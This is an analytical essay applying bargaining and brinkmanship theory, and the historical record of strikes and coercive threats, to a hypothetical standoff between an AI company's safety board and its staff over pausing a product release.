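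Handling the disputes one at a time doesn't solve this. If all three players have a reputation of 10% and the disputes are equally valuable, the central player still gives in to its first opponent immediately 31% of the time, whereas two equals in an isolated dispute would both start by holding out. Confidential settlements can make matters worse, because outsiders who see only that a dispute has ended can't rule out that the board gave in. A board that wins should therefore make sure its other opponents know.

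It may also help to keep the disputes visibly different in kind, because a reputation carries over from one dispute to another only if opponents treat both as tests of the same resolve. Investors who see a board give way on staff pay needn't conclude that it would give way on a dangerous release.

### Commitments that are costly or can fail

A committed type in Abreu and Gul's model can't back down. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), anyone can back down, but the penalty grows with the amount they concede. An extreme demand can therefore strengthen the opponent's commitment by leaving it no tolerable way to retreat. Suppose the penalty is half the amount conceded, and the board and staff each demand 75%. A board that gave in would get 25%, 50 points less than it demanded, and the 25-point penalty would leave it with nothing, so it might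 as well hold out. If the staff had demanded only 55%, the board would get 45%, lose 15 points to the penalty and keep 30%.

Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Kambe in which both sides start out flexible and may become committed to whatever they have demanded. Neither can see whether the other has become committed. They avoid a contest by choosing demands that add up to exactly the whole and that would, in a contest, make each side certain of the other's commitment at the same time. If the two sides were equally patient, and the board had a 2% chance of becoming committed and its opponent a 10% chance, the board would ask for 37% and get it immediately.

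A board and its staff will probably face each other again over later releases. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who bargain repeatedly, can commit themselves at a cost each time, and start each round with their previous division as the default. Giving in sets a precedent, so players have a reason to resist even when the present dispute is minor. But the paper also finds equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs demand equal shares almost every time. Without precedents, any player in the model who chose to commit would demand the whole.

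Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, found that flexible players imitate obstinate ones and engage in brinkmanship if they aren't sure when a deadline will arrive. Agreements cluster at the very start and near the deadline. A board and staff who both expect a rival to launch soon might therefore stay deadlocked until the launch looks imminent.

### When the other side can leave

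A reputation for never yielding is useful only if it makes opponents concede, and some may leave instead. In Compte and Jehiel's model, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, both players can walk away. If each would get 0.40 by leaving and 0.25 by conceding, either would leave once convinced that the other was committed to never yielding. Neither gains by seeming committed, so they settle immediately on the terms they would have reached if there were no players who never yield.

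For a board, this means a tough reputation works on staff who have nowhere better to go and drives away those who do. Fanning and Wolitzky think the objection matters most when there are only a few committed types, all making aggressive demands. With a wider range of types, players make more moderate demands, and conceding becomes better than leaving. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) studies a seller facing a buyer whose outside option is private. When committed types are very rare and varied enough, the seller chooses a fairly low price and the buyer either accepts or leaves at once, so there is no long contest in which a reputation could help.

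### How people behave in experiments

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Participants made demands and, if these were incompatible, waited for one side to concede. Some didn't know whether they faced another participant or a computer that would never move from a fixed demand. They made the computer's demand more often than participants who knew they faced a person, so people seem to see the benefit of appearing stubborn. Many still asked for an equal split, and disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts.

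Fairness may be one source of stubbornness. In an early experiment by Roth and Malouf, which Fanning and Wolitzky discuss, pairs of players divided the chance of winning a prize worth three times as much to one of them. Agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75% chance for the player who valued the prize less, which would equalise their expected winnings. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chance equally. A board might therefore seem committed more easily if its demand follows from a principle that the staff recognise, such as a safety threshold the company published before the dispute.

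These early experiments also contradict part of the theory, because small changes in a demand did not lead to immediate agreement. If the same holds for boards, a board that shortens its pause by a week needn't expect its position to collapse completely. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite eBay data in which only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement. This is consistent with stubbornness being fairly common, but it could have other causes. Fanning and Wolitzky call the use of these models to explain real negotiations "a wide open area".

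### Can a safety body be a committed type?

A player can have good reasons never to concede, although Abreu and Gul called their committed types "irrational". In Pei and Vairo's *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2023), a seller whose production cost is higher than the price on offer would lose money by accepting, so its refusal is credible. A safety board is in the same position if it believes releasing the product would be worse than letting the company collapse.

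Few boards can be sure of that, because the company's collapse may not stop the product. Suppose the board expects a release to do 100 units of harm. If it holds out, there is a 90% chance that the staff will join a less careful rival and release a version that does 130. Holding out then leads to 117 units of expected harm, so a board that cares only about safety should concede. Staff who make the same calculation will know this, so their offers from the rival weaken the board's commitment even if the directors don't mind losing the company. A regulator whose rules bind every seller in a market is a more plausible committed type, because blocking the product keeps it out of that market.

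A committed type also never changes its mind, but a safety body should when the evidence changes. If the board lifts its pause after a new round of tests, outsiders may not know whether it did so because of the tests or because of pressure from staff. The board can reduce this confusion by announcing, when the pause begins, which results would end it.

A board also has several members, so its ability to hold out depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of five directors has an independent 20% chance of being committed. If a majority can lift the pause, the board will hold out forever only if at least three directors are committed, which has about a 6% chance. If lifting it takes a unanimous vote, one committed director is enough, and the chance rises to 67%. But opponents who can replace directors don't have to outlast them, and Abreu and Gul's model doesn't let one player replace another.

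The board doesn't have to be committed to never yielding if others think it might be. Abreu and Gul defend their assumption by pointing out that a small initial suspicion that a player is committed can become a strong belief as the player keeps holding out. This helps a board less if the staff suspect it will be stubborn only for a time. Fanning and Wolitzky report a result by Wolitzky about players who behave exactly like committed ones for a long time and then give in. If such players are more common than truly committed ones, opponents will wait for them to yield. So staff who believe that principled boards usually relent after a month will plan to hold out for at least that long.

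Past decisions help a body build a reputation for never yielding only if it made them under pressure. OpenAI's safety committee has twice requested a delay and met no pushback, but a committee willing to yield would have made the same requests, so they should hardly have changed the OpenAI committee's reputation.

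## Threats that risk a disaster both sides want to avoid

A board may be able to withstand a long dispute and still fear that the company will fall apart before it ends. Staff who threaten to make that happen are hard to believe, since most of them would lose by it too. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the people making the threat do something that makes the disaster more likely, rather than claim they would choose it.

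Schelling illustrates such threats with two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows, the other won't believe it, because both would drown. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whatever either of them intends, so the other has a good reason to row. The danger has to be real, so a government must take some step that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, not just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. For staff, publishing a resignation letter can be such a step.

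Schelling's sources of chance in a nuclear crisis include false alarms, mechanical failures and panic. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott stress that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control. These differences probably matter more in a company, where one exhausted senior engineer who quits in anger may lead a whole team to leave too.

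Surviving one such episode doesn't show that the risk was small, any more than surviving a round of Russian roulette does. A board that has survived one staff revolt may be overconfident in the next.

### The greatest risk a body will bear

Let V be what winning is worth to the body and D what it loses in a disaster, both measured from conceding, which counts as 0. If the body could be sure of winning by running a risk r of disaster, its expected result would be (1 − r)V − rD. This is better than conceding as long as:

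r < V / (V + D)

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this limit a state's resolve. If winning is worth 40 to a board and the company's collapse would cost it 160 (D), the board will hold out against a risk of collapse of up to 20%. If it regards collapse as only slightly worse than conceding, so that D is 10, its limit is 80%. If D is 360, its limit is 10%.

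A risk that builds up week by week works much like a holding cost. Schelling compares a 1% weekly chance of disaster to losing 1% of the full loss from the disaster every week. For the board with a D of 160, that adds 1.6 a week to its other losses. Risk that the board has already survived shouldn't affect its decision to continue. After 20 weeks it has run a total risk of about 18%, but it should carry on if it expects to win soon.

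### A contest of rising risk

In Powell's model of brinkmanship, the danger grows while a crisis lasts, and each side decides when to quit. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the risk that had built up by the time the loser quit.

If everyone knows which side has the higher limit, there is no crisis. The side with the lower limit can't win, so it would rather give in than run any risk. Crises occur when each side thinks its own limit may be higher.

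Most sides stop well short of their limit, which is the greatest risk of disaster they would run if doing so guaranteed victory. They stop short because, in a real crisis, running a little more risk only makes victory somewhat more likely. In Powell's example, each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's limit is 10% or less, and a state whose own limit is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

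The rule for wars of attrition with private values gives a similar pattern when V/D replaces the prize divided by the holding cost and accumulated risk replaces time. The table assumes that V is 40 and that each side thinks the other's V/D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Loss in a disaster (D) | Limit if sure of winning | Accumulated risk at which the body gives in |
|---|---|---|
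| 360 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 160 | 20% | 4% |
| 80 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 44% | 55% |

The body in the last row goes past its own limit because, again, the risk it has already survived no longer counts.

Raising the risk faster doesn't necessarily help the side that does it. Powell cites a result by Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, both sides quit sooner and run the same total risk. Staff who double the weekly chance of collapse may therefore only shorten the dispute. The more resolute side doesn't always win, either. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, which models the contest differently, finds that a state with greater resolve may be less likely to prevail.

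The shared danger can also make people act more forcefully. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that long conflicts leave more time for accidents, so each side has a reason to make them short and one-sided. He uses this to explain the Soviet Union's swift repression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956. A board that fears collapse might likewise do better to appoint a new chief executive within a day than to negotiate for two weeks.

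### Threats in small doses

Someone who can carry out a threat only by destroying everything has little bargaining power. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, prove this for an aggressor who would be worse off after a war and can't commit to starting one. The victim concedes nothing because it knows the aggressor would rather do nothing than fight.

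The result changes if the aggressor can repeatedly take a visible step that has only a small probability, p, of leading to war. Suppose the victim's continued payments are worth 40 to the aggressor, and it would lose 360 in a war. Taking the step is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 40 is at least p × 360, so p can be up to 10%. This is the same limit as before, applied to the side making the threat. The aggressor has a reason to take the step every time the victim refuses, because letting one refusal pass would lead the victim to expect no punishment for the next. In one equilibrium, the victim gives up almost everything it has to lose and the aggressor never has to take the step.

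Schwarz and Sonin's example is Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. Publishing them would have embarrassed the king but also ruined d'Eon, so the court dismissed his demands for money and permission to stay in England. He then printed a pamphlet with a few fragments of the letters and hints that there was more. The court gave him an allowance and let him stay.

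Staff can also resign in small groups, such as ten people each week. But Schwarz and Sonin note that in their model, a blackmailer who can do harm only a limited number of times gets nothing. The last group would have nothing to gain by leaving, so the board needn't fear its departure, and the same reasoning applies to the group before it. A small chance that any further resignation sets off a general collapse is harder for the board to dismiss, because that risk doesn't run out the way the groups do. Their model also has an equilibrium in which the victim never pays, so threatening harm in small steps can work but isn't guaranteed to.

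The doses of risk also need to be small because the disaster may strike while the other side is still trying to comply. For this reason, Schelling warned that too big a threat can defeat its purpose. If staff create a 30% daily risk of collapse and the board needs three days to meet and reverse its decision, the company has a 66% chance of collapsing first. At a 1% daily risk, the chance is 3%.

### Why concessions cluster at deadlines

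In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible side that waits loses only through the delay in getting the share it could have had by conceding. If a deadline might arrive at any moment and leave both sides with nothing, waiting also risks losing that share altogether. With h as the chance per week that the deadline arrives, each side's concession rate becomes:

λ = (r + h)(1 − a) / (2a − 1)

If the winner gets 75% and the discount rate is 0.1 a week, each side concedes at a rate of 0.05 a week while the deadline is remote. Once h reaches 1 a week, that rate rises to 0.55, eleven times as high. People therefore hold out until the danger is close.

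Fanning's supplement to his paper on deadlines extends the argument to a deadline whose date everyone knows. In professional sport, two teams may agree on a transfer before midnight and still lose it because they can't finish the paperwork. Nobody knows exactly when it becomes too late to agree, so the risk rises before the official deadline. A board that plans to give way at the last minute could find that its lawyers need another day. According to Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*, the 2011 US debt-ceiling dispute made a strong impression on him as a doctoral student. Congress argued for weeks and reached a deal just in time to avoid a default.

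Deadlines also reduce the advantage of patience. Fanning found that when obstinate players are extremely rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution however impatient each side is. This division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A patient board should therefore not accept a deadline, such as a date on which staff will resign together, unless it would cope better than the staff if the date passed without a deal.

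### What concern for outsiders changes

Directors who care about the people a product might hurt gain more by blocking it, which raises V and the risk they will accept. But their concern also raises D if the disaster would put people at risk too. Suppose a board has a V of 40 and a D of 160, then learns that if the company collapsed, its staff would rebuild the product at a rival with fewer safeguards. If that adds 200 to D, raising it to 360, the most risk the board will accept falls from 20% to 10%.

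Some bodies consider the end of their organisation tolerable, as at least one OpenAI director did in 2023, according to later testimony. Such a body might have a D of only 10 and a limit of 80%. But if departing staff would take the danger with them, the extra 200 raises its D to 210 and lowers its limit to 16%. Willingness to lose the organisation therefore helps a body hold out mainly when the danger would end with the organisation.

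Which effect is stronger depends on A, the harm to outsiders if the body concedes, and B, the harm to them if the disaster happens. For a body that cares only about outsiders, V is A and D is B − A, so its limit is A/B. The board in the previous section's example expected 100 units of harm from a release and 130 from a rival's version, so its limit was 77%. It was right to concede because it put the chance of losing its staff to the rival at 90%, but it should have held out if it had put that chance at 70%.

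Most directors also have personal interests. Concern for outsiders raises their limit if A/B is higher than the limit they would set from self-interest alone, and lowers it if A/B is lower. If directors would personally gain 10 by winning and lose 90 in a collapse, their selfish limit is 10%. Giving the harms of 100 and 130 the same weight as their own gains and losses raises it to 48%. If they would instead gain 90 and lose 10, the same weighting lowers their limit from 90% to 83%. Concern for outsiders therefore makes timid directors much bolder unless the disaster would be many times worse than the release, but it can restrain directors who were already stubborn for other reasons.

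If B is less than A, a body that cares only about outsiders will accept any level of risk rather than give in. Brinkmanship can't work on it, because Powell's model requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in. A regulator may be in this position when a company threatens to leave the market, as long as losing the product's benefits wouldn't hurt people more than the product would.

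Opponents of a safety board therefore have an incentive to make the disaster look worse for safety. A job offer from a careless rival gives staff more leverage over directors who care about the public than over directors who don't. The board can reduce this leverage by making B smaller, for instance by publishing its safety methods for the rival to use or by supporting rules that would also bind the rival. It should also be sceptical of anyone who is certain about B, since neither side can measure it well during a dispute.

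### When patients bear the cost of a strike

Hospital strikes show that people will continue a dispute that harms outsiders, even in a profession devoted to helping them. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2012) matched nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004 to hospital discharge records and controlled for lasting differences between hospitals. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. For example, if 20 in every 1,000 patients would normally have died, about 24 would have died during a strike.

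Sicker patients don't seem to explain this. In an earlier version with slightly higher estimates, Gruber and Kleiner found little change in patients' demographics, illness severity or intensity of treatment. They concluded that the hospitals stayed open but gave worse care.

The study doesn't show whether concern for patients made either side give in sooner. It may not have, partly because four extra deaths among 1,000 patients are hard to notice from inside a hospital, where people die every week anyway. A safety team that walks out while its company keeps releasing products could do similar damage without anyone noticing at the time. Lawmakers limited hospital workers' ability to threaten strikes. According to NBER's *Evidence on the Effects of Nurses' Strikes* (2010), US collective bargaining laws excluded hospitals for three decades longer than other sectors because of fears for patients'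 health.

### How often threats between states succeed

Nobody has counted how often brinkmanship works against boards, but political scientists have tried to do so for states. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state threatened force to make another change an existing situation. These threats are the closest parallel to demands that a board reverse a decision it has already made. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41%.

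| Threats in Sechser's data | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 18% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 46% |
| Challenger mobilised or made another show of force | 50% |
| No show of force | 12.5% |

Strong states may do badly because they make more ambitious demands, or because targets that would yield do so before an explicit threat. Sechser suggests that a target has more reason to protect its reputation when the challenger is powerful. A board facing a government might think the same way, since a government that wins once can come back with another demand. The figures for shows of force fit Schelling's claim that the danger has to be real, though states that mobilise may be the ones that care most. Sechser presents all of these as simple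 comparisons that don't control for other differences.

Researchers disagree about how well nuclear threats work, partly because they count different outcomes as success. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) looked at 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, but Sechser counts only challengers that obtained a change. He found only six successes in 33 cases (18%), and he thinks just one of the six plausibly involved a threat to use nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear threats meant to force a change at 30%.

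Sechser also counts a threat as a failure when the target refuses and is then forced to comply, as when Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a US-led coalition drove it out. By the same rule, a threat against a board would count as a failure if the directors refused to yield and shareholders then replaced them. The 41% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a body that refuses will keep its position.

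It is even less clear that deliberately creating a shared risk has ever worked. According to Gleditsch, a recent book by Dan Reiter found essentially no cases of brinkmanship leading to successful coercion. The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious candidate. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start one, and that they consciously used this risk to influence Soviet choices. A numerical model of the crisis by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) suggests that it came very close to the brink. But even if officials manipulated the risk, it may not have been what made the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles, since the Soviets also faced a direct military threat. If Reiter is right, a board should worry more about losses that opponents can inflict with certainty than about opponents who gamble with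 the company's survival.

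## Who gave in during strikes, and what predicted it

Each day of a strike brings a certain loss to both sides, and governments have recorded strikes far more thoroughly than threats between states. Among the recorded strikes, American ones from the 1880s most closely resemble a war of attrition. Card and Olson (1995), in *Bargaining Power, Strike Durations, and Wage Outcomes*, describe them as "winner-take-all", with workers either winning a clear rise or going back at the old wage.

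The US Bureau of Labor tried to list every strike from 1881 to 1886. Its agents searched newspapers and trade journals, then visited each place and questioned both sides. *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* (Geraghty and Wiseman, 2007) used the records of 13 states to test the version of the model in which neither side knows the other's costs. Its sample was 2,113 wage strikes, 89% of which the agents had classed as a clear win or loss.

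One of the longest strikes of the period began in Ohio's Hocking Valley in June 1884. The mine owners, short of customers and facing fierce competition, announced a wage cut on a Friday, and nearly 1,800 miners walked out the following Monday. The owners had expected resistance but thought it would soon collapse, so they waited for two weeks. The miners believed the owners wanted to crush their union. They held out for almost nine months, much longer than the owners had expected, and accepted the owners' terms on 18 March 1885.

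### What helped workers win

Geraghty and Wiseman measured the prize by the wage change in dispute, both per worker and for the whole workforce. The change per worker averaged 21 cents on a daily wage of $1.79. They couldn't observe holding costs directly, so they used circumstances that should affect them. Strikers lose more if their old wage was high, if few other jobs are available or if the weather is cold. A firm loses more if its output is valuable and most of its employees are out, and less if it relies on machines. For output and machinery, they had to use averages for the firm's area and, where possible, its industry.

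Every measure of cost had the effect the model predicts. The table shows how much each one changed the workers' chance of winning, in percentage points, as estimated by two methods.

| Change | Assuming straight-line effects | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Strike begins in spring or summer | +17 | +7.5 |
| Half a month more local unemployment per year | −18 | −2.6 |
| All employees strike instead of half | +9 | +1.8 |
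| Firm's annual output is $100,000 higher | +4 | +1.5 |
| Firm has $1,000 more capital per worker | −13 | −2.7 |
| Unskilled work nearby pays 10 cents a day more | +4 | less than +0.1 |

Even the smaller estimates may be too high. The Bureau recorded wages before and after each strike but not what the losing side had wanted. Geraghty and Wiseman could therefore measure what was at stake only when wages had changed, which left 1,108 strikes. Every win in this sample is a strike for a rise (746 strikes), and every loss is a strike against a cut (362). If workers ask for rises mainly where jobs are plentiful, low unemployment will seem to help them win even if it doesn't. Strikes for rises were also shorter, with a median of 7 days, compared with 24 days for strikes against cuts.

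Geraghty and Wiseman partly checked for this by predicting the outcomes of almost all the wage strikes, including those they had left out. Among strikes for a rise, the average predicted chance of success was 53% where workers won and 49% where they lost. Among strikes against a cut, the averages were 45% and 38%. Holding costs therefore seem to help predict who wins, but only weakly.

The strike results match those of the laboratory experiments with private costs, in which the side with lower costs usually outlasted the other. A board is probably right to build up reserves.

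Strikes also lasted longer when more was at stake. An extra $100 a day in the disputed wage bill added about five days. When the workers' predicted chance of winning was between 40% and 60%, a strike lasted about 11 days longer than an otherwise similar strike with more lopsided odds, a large difference given that the median strike lasted 11 days. All the measures together explain only about a tenth of the variation in length. Personal stubbornness and luck may account for much of the rest.

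In 11 of the 1,108 strikes, the firm permanently replaced all the strikers, so the strike never really ended. A small chance of never yielding, like this 1%, leaves the model with a single equilibrium.

### Missing strikes and the effect of a union

The Bureau missed many strikes. Bittarello (2019), in *Essays on Labor History*, cites a finding that local newspapers in Terre Haute, Indiana, mentioned at least twice as many strikes as the official reports. Bittarello searched for other missing strikes in the first half of 1881 and found six in Chicago, where the report lists 46, and three in Milwaukee, where it lists three. Short strikes and strikes without union approval seem most likely to be missing. The Bureau also split some large strikes into several entries, so its 5,407 entries cover only 3,902 strikes. Entries from the same strike tend to share an outcome, so treating them as independent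 makes a study's results look more certain than they are.

Card and Olson (1992), an earlier version of Card and Olson's study, covers about 2,000 disputes. It found that workers had more bargaining power when a union had ordered the strike and when fewer workers took part. Bittarello re-estimated a simple version of their model. If workers would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning, Card and Olson's original figures imply that union backing raised it to about 69%. With data from every state, the figure is about 58%. The number of strikers mattered less, and ten times as many strikers lowered a 50% chance only to about 45%.

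Such comparisons may understate the effect of unions, because workers with union support took on stronger employers. To correct for this, Bittarello used the locations of branches of the Knights of Labor, a mass union that grew rapidly in the 1880s, to predict which strikes would have union support. On this estimate, union support raised the success rate of strikes from 38% to 70%, but Bittarello found no evidence that it led employers who gave in to concede more. If this carries over to companies, organised staff are a greater threat to a board than a larger number who have only signed the same letter.

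### How the odds changed as a strike went on

Card and Olson found that workers became less likely to win the longer a strike lasted. Biggs (2002), in *Strikes as Sequences of Interaction*, traced this day by day in Chicago in May 1886, when 64,000 workers walked out within two working days to demand shorter hours, mostly with no loss of pay. Each day, 3.0% of the employers and 4.6% of the groups of workers still in dispute gave in. If these rates had stayed constant, workers would have given in first about 60% of the time.

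Workers and employers were about equally likely to give in during the first week. In the second week, workers began to give in much more often, and after that they were far more likely to give in than employers.

The war of attrition explains part of this. Weak employers concede early, so workers who are still out after two weeks mostly face strong ones. But weak groups of workers concede early too, so this alone can't explain why the odds moved in the employers' favour. Workers probably ran out of savings faster than employers ran out of money. The police also made picketing impossible after someone threw a bomb at a meeting in Haymarket Square on 4 May. Card and Olson found that workers had substantially less bargaining power after the bombing, but Biggs warns against overstating its effect, because strikes throughout the decade followed the same pattern.

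A safety board may gain less from waiting than these employers did. Engineers with savings and job offers don't lose bargaining power every week the way unpaid labourers do, and each one who leaves weakens the board's position.

By November, nearly half of the Chicago employers who gave in had withdrawn their concessions, and only a third of the workers who had gained anything still had it. Employers who had given in after a few days were the most likely to withdraw. Employers were more likely to keep a concession than to withdraw it only when workers had taken at least two weeks to win it.

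Biggs's explanation is that an employer could concede to gain time, because it kept its power to act later. The McCormick harvester company gave in to its foundry workers in April 1885 and by August had installed machines that did part of their work. A board that lifts a pause might likewise hold firm over the next release if it keeps its members and powers. But it can't undo any harm the first release caused.

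### Why so few strikes ended in compromise

Fewer than 9% of American strikes ended in compromise between 1881 and 1885, compared with 36% between 1938 and 1941. Card and Olson suggested that many of the early strikes were about whether the employer would recognise a union, which left no room for compromise. Geraghty and Wiseman found evidence against this explanation, since compromise became less likely by more than ten percentage points once unions were legal in a state, or workers in the same place and industry had won an earlier strike. Strikes were also about 35 days shorter where unions were legal, so recognition may have been part of what was at stake, but it doesn't seem to be why the two sides refused to compromise.

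Geraghty and Wiseman instead blame distrust, the lack of an impartial arbitrator and the small amount of money there was to divide.

Distrust was sometimes justified. Jay Gould's Wabash Railroad lost a strike to the Knights of Labor in 1885 and agreed to reverse a wage cut and recognise the union, but Gould then began firing union officials. Courts in most states would not enforce such agreements. Distrust can be just as damaging in a safety dispute. If a board offers a two-week pause instead of an indefinite one, staff may suspect that the board will find a reason to add two more weeks, and the board may suspect that managers will rush the repair.

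Without an arbitrator, one side had to propose any compromise, and this looked like weakness. During a strike at a New Haven brass foundry in 1886, a representative of the Knights of Labor asked the manufacturers' association to discuss terms. The association's president insisted that the men return unconditionally, and they surrendered later that day. A neutral party can suggest a settlement without revealing anything about either side, but workers in the 1880s generally saw the government as an ally of business. Companies and regulators can usually turn to a court, but a board and its staff seldom have anyone comparable. They could appoint an outside evaluator to judge disputed test results, and should do so before any dispute starts, because proposing one later may look like weakness.

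A lack of money to divide probably matters least in safety disputes at rich companies. Compromises made up about 11% of strike outcomes between 1880 and 1896, when prices were falling, and 38% from 1916 to 1921, when inflation averaged about 10% a year. Perhaps employers could more easily afford pay rises in the later period. A company with plenty of cash can compensate staff for income they lose in a pause, which may satisfy those worried about their shares but not those who think the pause is a mistake.

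Geraghty and Wiseman found that compromise was also rare in some industries dominated by a few large firms. They suggest that employers who cooperated with one another could wait out a strike cheaply and had little reason to make concessions. Safety boards at rival companies might gain a similar advantage by pausing at the same time, since staff and customers would have fewer alternatives.

### Strikes as evidence of what a firm can afford

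Most strikes since the 1930s have been over how large a pay rise should be, not whether there would be one. Economists often explain these strikes by saying that the firm knows its profits and the union doesn't, and that the firm can reveal them believably only by enduring a dispute.

Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, worked out how long each firm would wait. Let v be what the workforce is worth to the firm, which only the firm knows. The union starts with a wage demand that any firm with a value of m or more will accept. A firm with a lower value refuses, waits, and then offers a lower wage, which the union accepts because the wait has shown that the firm is telling the truth. In the simplest case:

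share of the contract period spent in dispute = 1 − v/m

Suppose m is 100 and the contract would run for 2.7 years, the average in the data. With interest at 10% a year, a firm with a value of 98 waits about 17 days, and one with a value of 95 waits about 43 days. A firm with a value of 100 could wait 43 days to pretend its value was 95, but the delay would cost it more than it saved in wages.

If this is right, longer strikes should end in lower wages. Cramton and Tracy's model predicts that wages fall by about 3% for every 100 days a strike lasts. They note that this fits a study of American contracts by Sheena McConnell, whereas David Card found no decline in Canada. In *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, Tracy tested other predictions on major American contracts from 1973 to 1977. Strikes were more likely and lasted longer when the union was less certain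 about the firm's future profits. They were rarer and shorter when there was more money to share, which agrees with Geraghty and Wiseman's explanation of strikes in the 1880s.

The 1880s strikes don't fit the theory well. Geraghty and Wiseman found that an extra day on strike lowered the final wage by less than 0.14 cents a day. If the average firm lost all its output during a strike, it would have needed more than 16 months of lower wages to recover the cost of that extra day. Even if it lost only a fraction of its output, holding out just to get a lower wage would have been a poor investment. Both sides also took trouble to appear able to hold out, which the workers would have had no reason to do if only the firm had something to hide. In a safety dispute, both the board and the staff usually have something to hide, so the war of attrition is probably the better model.

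Another theory holds that strikes become rarer when they cost the two sides more in total. *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes* (2017) lists four studies that strongly support this, one that moderately supports it and three that don't. Its explanation for the disagreement is that higher costs make a union quicker to concede, which encourages the firm to hold out, so strikes can become more common. Similarly, if a company makes resignation more expensive for staff, for instance by delaying when they can sell their shares, its board might be more willing to provoke a dispute.

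### Working on without a contract

American union members can generally keep working under the terms of an expired contract while talks continue, instead of striking. Cramton and Tracy studied 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. In 47% of them, the workers stayed on the job under the expired contract without striking, and 10% led to a strike.

Workers who stay on the job under the old contract can put pressure on the firm by doing only what that contract requires, and customers may hesitate to place orders. This costs both sides much less than a strike. In a numerical example, Cramton and Tracy assume that productivity falls by 6% when workers stay on the job in this way and by 25% when they strike and the firm hires temporary replacements.

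Whether the union strikes or keeps working depends mainly on the old wage, which its members receive only while they work. Suppose the workforce is worth about 100 to the firm and strikers could earn 35 elsewhere. Under Cramton and Tracy's other assumptions, the union strikes if the old wage is below about 44 and keeps working if it is higher. Unions should therefore strike more often after inflation has reduced the value of the old wage, or when falling unemployment makes temporary jobs easier to find. Several studies of American and Canadian bargaining have found this.

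The model predicts that a dispute will last equally long whether the union strikes or keeps working without a new contract. Even if a strike costs the firm a hundred times as much per day, the wage it eventually has to pay also falls a hundred times as fast in the model, so waiting is just as worthwhile. The data roughly fit this prediction, with a median of 27 days for strikes and 32 for periods of working without a new contract. A deadline mattered here too. Excluding contracts that the two sides renegotiated early, only 12% of settlements came before the old contract expired. Of the negotiations still open on the expiry date, 15% ended that day, and 24% of the remainder ended the next.

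Well-paid staff who object to a board's decision may be more likely to slow down than to resign. They lose little by slowing down, and they can keep it up for as long as a more dramatic protest. A slowdown is also hard for a board to counter, because engineers who do only what their contracts require have given it no grounds to dismiss them. A board that prepares only for mass resignations may overlook this threat.

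### What strikers gain now

Strikes in the United States have become less effective. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, found that before the 1980s wages rose by 5% to 10% after a strike. Since then, strikers' wages have not risen on average, and their hours and benefits haven't improved either. The number of workers on strike fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. Rosenfeld, in *Desperate measures*, examined nearly every authorised stoppage from 1984 to 2002 and also found that strikes no longer raised pay, even in industries and regions where unions remained fairly strong.

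Some strikes may have prevented a wage cut, so an average gain of zero doesn't mean that employers won every strike. But the decline shows that the same threat can lose its force within a few years. Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute the decline partly to structural changes in the labour market. AI engineers with several job offers are in a very different market from most strikers since 1980, but their position could also weaken quickly if companies needed fewer of them.

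### Threats that worked without a strike

In April 1881, foundry workers at McCormick threatened to strike unless the company raised piece rates by 15% and daily wages by 25 cents. The company granted increases before the deadline, so there was no strike for the Bureau of Labor to record.

Biggs could count such cases in Chicago because a state agency surveyed 432 firms about the events of May 1886, including those without strikes. Eighteen employers offered concessions before anyone asked. Workers made demands at 235 of the other firms, and almost a quarter of those employers agreed without a strike. Across the city, about 37,000 workers won shorter hours without striking, nearly as many as won them by striking. A record of strikes alone would have missed these workers, as well as those who wanted shorter hours but never asked because they expected to lose.

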